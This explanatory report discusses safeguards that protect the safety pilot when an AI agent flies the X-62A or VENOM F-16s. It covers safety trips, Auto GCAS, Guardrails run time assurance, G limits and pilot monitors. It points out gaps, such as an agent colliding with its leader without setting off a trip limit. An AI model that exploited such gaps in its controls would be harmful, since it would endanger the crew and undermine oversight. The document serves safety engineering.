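The ranking depends on the situation. Unnecessary intervention would rank higher if the aircraft were beside its leader, and G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC) would be less urgent if a proven automatic recovery system could act in time. The team should therefore rank each unsafe control action together with its situation, rather than give "pilot takes over too early" one permanent score.

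Counting entries would be a poor way to judge danger or the value of a precaution. Splitting a position report into speed, height and heading adds rows without making bad data more dangerous. Similarly, a precaution that covers 30 minor errors is not necessarily more valuable than one that prevents a single fatal error.

Ranking also brings back some of the judgement that STPA's supporters want to avoid. Reviewers may rank an unfamiliar scenario low because they find it hard to imagine. To limit this, the team could require a written reason before leaving any potentially fatal scenario without a protection. That reason should not rely on the safety pilot intervening if the scenario describes a pilot who is unable to do so.

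## Protections that work when the pilot cannot

An automatic protection can either return control to the safety pilot or fly the recovery itself. A safety trip returns control, so it works only if the pilot is fit to fly. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) turns the jet away from the ground without waiting for anyone on board. Run time assurance also acts without the pilot, though it may just correct the AI agent's commands and leave the agent flying.

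### What a safety trip does for an unconscious pilot

The X-62A's original flight control computer keeps running alongside the test software, according to Calspan (2022), the contractor for the simulation system. A trip therefore only has to disconnect the test software and steady the aircraft.

Hobbs and colleagues give examples of what the trips may monitor: airspeed, roll, roll rate, G, the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, sideways slip, and the position and speed of the control surfaces. The examples don't include height above the ground or distance to another aircraft, although the full list of more than 200 limits may. If it doesn't, an agent could fly smoothly into its leader without setting off a trip.

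The limits also keep the test inside a smaller range of speeds and manoeuvres than the jet can handle, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover, but only if the pilot is conscious. If a trip ends a hard turn in which the pilot has passed out, the G falls, which helps blood return to the brain, but nobody is flying. An F-16 with an untouched stick roughly holds its attitude and does not level its wings or climb on its own.

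The steadied jet, descending at 20 degrees and 400 knots, loses about 230 feet every second. From 5,000 feet above the ground it crashes after 22 seconds, while the average centrifuge subject needed 28 seconds to do anything purposeful. From 15,000 feet the pilot has 65 seconds. A high minimum altitude therefore makes a safety trip much more useful to a pilot who has passed out, but it rules out low-level tests.

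### How Auto GCAS recovers the aircraft

Most collision-avoidance systems on fighters used to warn the pilot and rely on the pilot to act (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*). Even a perfect warning would not have helped an unconscious pilot. An F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls that the older system usually warned late or very low, and sometimes called for a pull-up when none was needed.

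Auto GCAS takes control instead. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes how it works:

1. The system continuously predicts the aircraft's trajectory.
2. It compares the trajectory with the height of the terrain, using elevation data stored on board.
3. When the predicted trajectory touches the terrain profile, the system's autopilot takes over.
4. The autopilot rolls the jet abruptly upright.
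5. It pulls about 5 G until the jet is sure to clear the ground, then returns control.

A recovery that starts this late can succeed only if the prediction allows for the height the recovery uses. The F-16 in the earlier strafing example, diving at 30 degrees and 450 knots, loses 380 feet every second and needs roughly 600 feet for a 5 G pull-up. If it also takes one second to roll upright, the recovery uses about 980 feet, so the system would have to act slightly above that height to leave a margin.

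Starting the recovery three seconds earlier would add more than 1,100 feet of margin, but the system would interrupt many dives that a pilot meant to fly and could easily have ended, and pilots might start switching it off. The late trigger keeps these interruptions rare, but it leaves no time for a second attempt if the recovery goes wrong.

Before the system entered service, the U.S. Air Force counted 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were typical of real emergencies, the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 560. Real emergencies may include situations the testers did not think of, so the rate in service could be higher.

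On 5 May 2016, the system saved a student pilot from an allied country who was training with the Arizona Air National Guard. Thuloweit gives only his call sign, Ocho. Ocho rolled and pulled while watching his instructor's F-16, and the next thing he remembered was waking up to the word "recover". His vision usually narrowed gradually under high G, but that day he noticed no warning.

The instructor called "recover" several times, but the calls had no effect until Ocho woke, and by the time he heard them, Auto GCAS was already flying the recovery. Ocho says he was confused for about a second and then pulled as well, which added to the G, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. One second is far shorter than the usual confusion after G-LOC, but people who have just passed out judge time poorly.

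By the latest count, the ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave these figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, as NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December. Lockheed Martin's website has the same totals, so the count may not have changed for some time. The count is strong evidence that the system can rescue a pilot who has stopped flying, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent.

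Other air forces are still waiting for the automatic ground collision avoidance system. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up the installation. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that the US released new flight software for testing in July and that the tests were continuing in October. The US Navy also plans to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

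Auto GCAS has some weaknesses that matter for a safety pilot. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, explains that it relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. A wrong position or map could therefore make it act too late. The pilot can also override it, which protects against a faulty recovery, but a disoriented pilot who feels that the jet is rolling the wrong way might override a correct one. Auto GCAS also protects only against hitting the ground. Rolling upright could turn the jet towards another aircraft, so engineers have combined it with a system for avoiding mid-air collisions to form Auto ICAS.

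### Whether the AI-flown jets have it

No public account establishes that Auto GCAS works on the X-62A while an AI agent is flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the aircraft helped to develop Auto ICAS, so it has carried such software at some point. But the software is not always allowed to take control. During Have Raider, for example, the aircraft's mid-air collision system was in a record-only mode.

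The VENOM jets offer slightly more reason for optimism. DARPA writes that engineers automated the flight controls and sensors of a standard F-16 without changing its core software. If a jet had Auto GCAS before the conversion, it presumably still has it. DARPA does not mention Auto GCAS, though, and an unchanged program may behave differently when its commands conflict with those of a new device.

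Auto GCAS protects a safety pilot on either aircraft only if it stays on while the agent is flying, its commands override the agent's, and the agent does not resume the dive when the recovery ends. A simulator test could check all three conditions by having an agent fly towards the ground while the safety pilot does nothing. The VENOM team has a suitable F-16 simulator. King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* describes tests there to confirm that the autonomy cannot exceed its limits whatever commands it receives.

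### Run time assurance

Auto GCAS acts only when a crash is close. Run time assurance can act earlier and enforce other limits, such as the edge of the test range. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish several designs. A switching system replaces the agent's commands with a planned safety manoeuvre and then gives control back to the agent. A latched system keeps control longer, until the aircraft meets set conditions. A filter changes the agent's commands only as much as needed to keep the aircraft inside its limits, as the collision-avoidance software did in the Georgia Tech ship-searching experiment.

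The choice between a filter and a latched system matters if the pilot is unconscious. A filter lets the agent continue the test after a bad turn, and the agent may then make another. A latched system could fly level until the pilot answers a call, but every unnecessary activation would end the test point.

Guardrails, which Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A, blends two commands. One comes from the pilot or agent, and the other from a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. The software keeps calculating what would happen if the jet began the backup turn now. The smallest margin along that predicted path, *h*, determines how much weight the backup gets:

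> command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's or agent's command + λ × backup command
>
> λ = e^(−βh), or 1 if h is zero or less

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly λ rises as the margin shrinks. The illustrative figures below are for a pilot who rolls towards a boundary at 60 degrees per second, a backup that rolls away at 20 degrees per second, and a β of 0.5 per second of margin.

| Margin left | Weight on the backup (λ) | Resulting roll |
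|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.01 | 59 degrees per second towards the boundary |
| 4 seconds | 0.14 | 49 towards |
| 1 second | 0.61 | 11 towards |
| None | 1 | 20 away |

The pilot hardly notices the software when the aircraft is far from the limit. At the limit, the backup has complete control, whatever the pilot's condition.

### The Guardrails flights

Singletary and colleagues completed 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot gave the commands throughout and tried to break the limits in many of the tests.

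| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 G | Pulled hard, requesting far more than 4 G | G exceeded the limit by a fraction of 1 G |
| Between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | Jet stayed inside, but bounced gently near the limits |
| Edge of the permitted airspace | Flew straight at it, then kept rolling towards it | Jet turned parallel to the edge and stayed inside |
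| All three kinds together | Attacked the limits several times in 10 minutes | Airspace and height limits held, with slight excesses in G |

Fourteen successes cannot rule out a rare failure, but deliberate attempts to break the limits are more informative than the same number of uneventful flights. The real aircraft slightly exceeded the G limit at times because the software limited the commanded G, which the aircraft then overshot. A slightly lower setting would correct this.

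The 4 G limit would help prevent G-LOC. In the simple blood-pressure model, a relaxed pilot in a reclined F-16 seat loses the blood supply to the retina at a little over 4 G. But because the limit covers only peak G, an agent could still hold 4 G for a long time, or push down to 0.2 G and then immediately pull to 4 G, a sequence that causes the push-pull effect.

The backup turn can also be hard on the pilot. In one test Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees, and holding altitude at that angle takes 3.9 G. A 60-degree bank takes only 2 G, but at 400 knots it increases the turn radius from about 3,800 feet to 8,200. The software would have to begin the gentler turn at least 4,400 feet sooner, which leaves less airspace for the test.

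The bouncing near the height limits occurred because the weight on the backup rose and fell as the pilot pushed against the floor. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced it by giving the backup more control sooner, but they wanted the pilot to keep some authority close to the limits. That is reasonable when a fit pilot is flying, but there is less reason to preserve the authority of an untested agent when the person supervising it may be unconscious.

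Guardrails did not control airspeed, and the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. The backup turn relied on the jet being less than 90 degrees from upright, so it would not have suited the inverted start of the 2009 F-22 test points. Avoiding other aircraft was left for future work, so the fast wingman could still have hit its leader.

These flights also don't show how Guardrails would behave with an AI agent. An agent may change its commands faster than a person can, or respond strangely when the aircraft does something it did not command. Hobbs and colleagues planned to fly one neural network trained with run time assurance and another trained without it, which would help find such problems. An earlier simulation study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), put a neural network under similar software. The study used a model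 of the X-62A based on flight data, and the network controlled throttle, roll rate and G.

HAVE HOLIDAYS, flown in April 2026, came closer to what a safety pilot needs. The team tested the operating-limit rules and also put an outside developer's agent on the X-62A. Kohler does not name the limits or give results, so it is unclear whether the agent ever tried to cross one, or whether any rule accounted for the pilot's body.

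### Limits based on the pilot's body

Limiting the G the agent can command protects the pilot even if they are looking the wrong way. King quotes the VENOM team as aiming to ensure that commands cannot break the aircraft "or pilot", and the simulator tests also examine how to keep aggressive manoeuvres within the pilot's physical limits. The principle is right, but King gives no figures for peak G, how fast it may rise or how long it may last.

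Keeping the agent's G limits low will get harder. Aerospace America reports that the VENOM flights will start with dogfighting and should put agents in "exactly the same conditions" as human pilots in training. An agent held to 4 G would learn little about fighting an opponent that pulls 9 G. The team could start with low limits and raise them in steps, checking recordings of the pilot's breathing and straining before each increase.

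G limits do little to prevent the other impairments. A distracted pilot can miss another aircraft at 1 G, and a slow, gentle roll is more likely to cause the leans than a hard one. Lower G should reduce the G-excess illusion, though, and straining then distracts the pilot less from monitoring the agent.

### Other people who can step in

A second qualified pilot is the most flexible backup, because a person can recognise problems that engineers did not write limits for. But both people in an X-62A feel the same G, so a turn that makes one pass out may do the same to the other. They may also be watching the same opponent or feeling the same false sensation of banking. Their failures are therefore not independent.

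The backup pilot needs a clear rule for taking over. The crew could agree, for instance, that the backup pilot takes control after one unanswered call during a descent. The aircraft loses height while the backup pilot waits to be certain, and a pilot with A-LOC may look awake. The rule will sometimes interrupt a safety pilot who was merely busy, but at a safe altitude the crew loses little more than a test point. An engineer in the front seat could make the call but could not be expected to fly the recovery.

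Control room staff do not feel the G-forces, and the test conductor described by Hobbs and colleagues can see data from the aircraft and talk to the pilots. A call from the control room can therefore help a distracted pilot, and sometimes one who is fixated or disoriented. It cannot help an unconscious pilot, as the Arizona rescue showed.

A command sent straight to the aircraft would avoid this problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the X-62A's autonomy system allows control from the ground, so a button in the control room that levels the jet may be technically possible. It would need its own safety analysis, because the radio link could drop out, the command could arrive late, or someone on the ground with incomplete information could turn the jet towards the photography aircraft. An intruder might also gain access to the link.

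### Ending the test before anyone has to rescue it

Termination criteria are conditions agreed in advance for stopping a test. Hobbs and colleagues would have the safety pilot take control if an unexpected aircraft came close, and would end the test if conditions went outside the plan. Such rules spare a busy pilot a difficult judgement, but they do not help if the pilot fails to notice that a criterion has been met.

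Software can apply some of the criteria for stopping. "Stop below 10,000 feet" requires only a measurement of height, and the aircraft could respond by climbing instead of handing over control. A person still has to judge whether the agent is behaving strangely. Each numerical criterion the software handles leaves the pilot more attention for that judgement, provided that the pilot still checks height sometimes.

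Replacing the other aircraft with a simulation removes the danger of colliding with it, regardless of which of the five impairments affect the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues proposed that the wingman first follow a leader that exists only in a computer or a ground simulator. The agent receives the same kind of position data as it would from a real leader, but if it closes too fast and the pilot doesn't notice, there is no real leader to hit.

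The protection disappears as a programme matures. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then DARPA's manager for the VENOM flights, told Aerospace America that agents on the X-62A had received "perfect" information and fought simulated opponents, whereas the new flights would use the jets' real sensors. The plan is to move from one-against-one fights to four-against-four. The safety pilot will then have more traffic to watch as real opponents replace simulated ones.

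### Detecting an impaired pilot

Cameras, heart monitors or brain sensors could, in principle, alert the aircraft when its safety pilot can no longer cope. The usefulness of such a monitor depends on how quickly it detects the problem and how often it gives a false alarm. Research on workload does not provide these figures for safety pilots. In a 2026 simulator experiment, Hamann and colleagues distinguished harder tasks from easier ones, but they did not test how quickly a monitor could recognise a pilot who had failed.

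A false-alarm rate that sounds low can be far too high in practice. Suppose a monitor checks the pilot once a second and gives a false alarm in one check out of a thousand. In a three-minute test point it makes 180 checks, so if the errors are independent, it has a 16% chance of at least one false alarm. If the pilot is impaired in one test point out of a thousand, the team would get more than 160 false alarms for each real one.

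Requiring three bad readings in a row would remove most isolated errors, but it would add two seconds to the delay, and the fast wingman must begin its recovery within 1.5 seconds. The requirement would also do little about persistent errors, such as those caused by a sensor sliding along the pilot's forehead, which happened in the NASA and Sikorsky helicopter flights.

A safety pilot is harder to monitor than a pilot flying by hand. If a pilot in a dogfight stops moving the stick, something is probably wrong, but a safety pilot may correctly leave it alone for the whole test point. The monitor therefore has to use eye movements, breathing or replies to questions, and none of these detects every impairment. A disoriented pilot may answer promptly and look at the right instruments, and a fixated pilot appears to be watching closely.

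False alarms are tolerable if the response to an alarm is mild enough. At high altitude, the software could ease the turn to 2 G and ask the pilot to press a button. If the pilot responds, the test continues with a few seconds of spoiled data. If not, the software levels the jet and climbs. The software would need much better evidence before breaking away suddenly in close formation, because the manoeuvre could itself cause a collision.

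Auto GCAS avoids this difficulty because it measures where the aircraft is going and does not depend on why the pilot has failed to act. Pilot monitors make most sense as an addition to such protections, for example to end a long turn before an A-LOC becomes a G-LOC.

### Choosing a combination

In the table, "yes" means that the safeguard can prevent the accident even if the safety pilot does nothing. The entries are judgements based on how each safeguard works, and they assume that it is switched on and can override the agent.

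| Safeguard | Task saturation | Distraction | Target fixation | G-LOC or A-LOC | Spatial disorientation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety trip | Partly | Partly | Partly | No, unless there is height to spare | Partly | Ends the test point and hands over suddenly |
| Auto GCAS | Yes, for terrain | Yes, for terrain | Yes, for terrain | Yes, for terrain | Yes, for terrain, unless overridden | Can fail with bad position or map data |
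| Run time assurance | Yes, for its set limits | Yes, for its set limits | Yes, for its set limits | Yes, for its set limits | Only if it stays on after takeover | Takes away airspace and may interfere with the test |
| Limits on G and its onset | No | No | No | Reduces the risk | Reduces some illusions | Restricts what the agent can demonstrate |
| Second qualified pilot | Yes | Yes | Yes, if watching something else | Yes, if still conscious | Yes, if not also disoriented | Takes a seat and may cause confusion over control |
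| Control-room call | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Adds radio work |
| Simulated opponent | Yes, for that collision | Yes, for that collision | Yes, for that collision | Yes, for that collision | Yes, for that collision | Less realistic test |
| Pilot-state monitor | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | Promising, but may be slow | Weak | False alarms and uncomfortable equipment |

A formation test and a dogfight need different combinations of protections. For a wingman closing fast on its leader, software that limits closing speed should come first, because Auto GCAS does not prevent a collision with the leader and a G limit would rarely matter. For a diving turn at high G, the priorities should be Auto GCAS and limits on the turn.

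More safeguards create more ways for them to interfere with each other. A turn away from the range boundary might point the jet at a hill while Auto GCAS is levelling the wings, and the pilot might then wake up and pull the stick. The team has to decide in advance which command takes priority. Normally, avoiding an imminent crash should come before staying inside the range. After an automatic recovery, the agent should stay disconnected until a fit pilot deliberately switches it back on.

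A useful rehearsal is to run the planned test points in a simulator and have the safety pilot stop acting at different moments. One of these should be just after the pilot presses the disengage switch, when some protections may have switched off with the agent. Any run that ends in a crash shows where the real flight still depends on the pilot being able to act.
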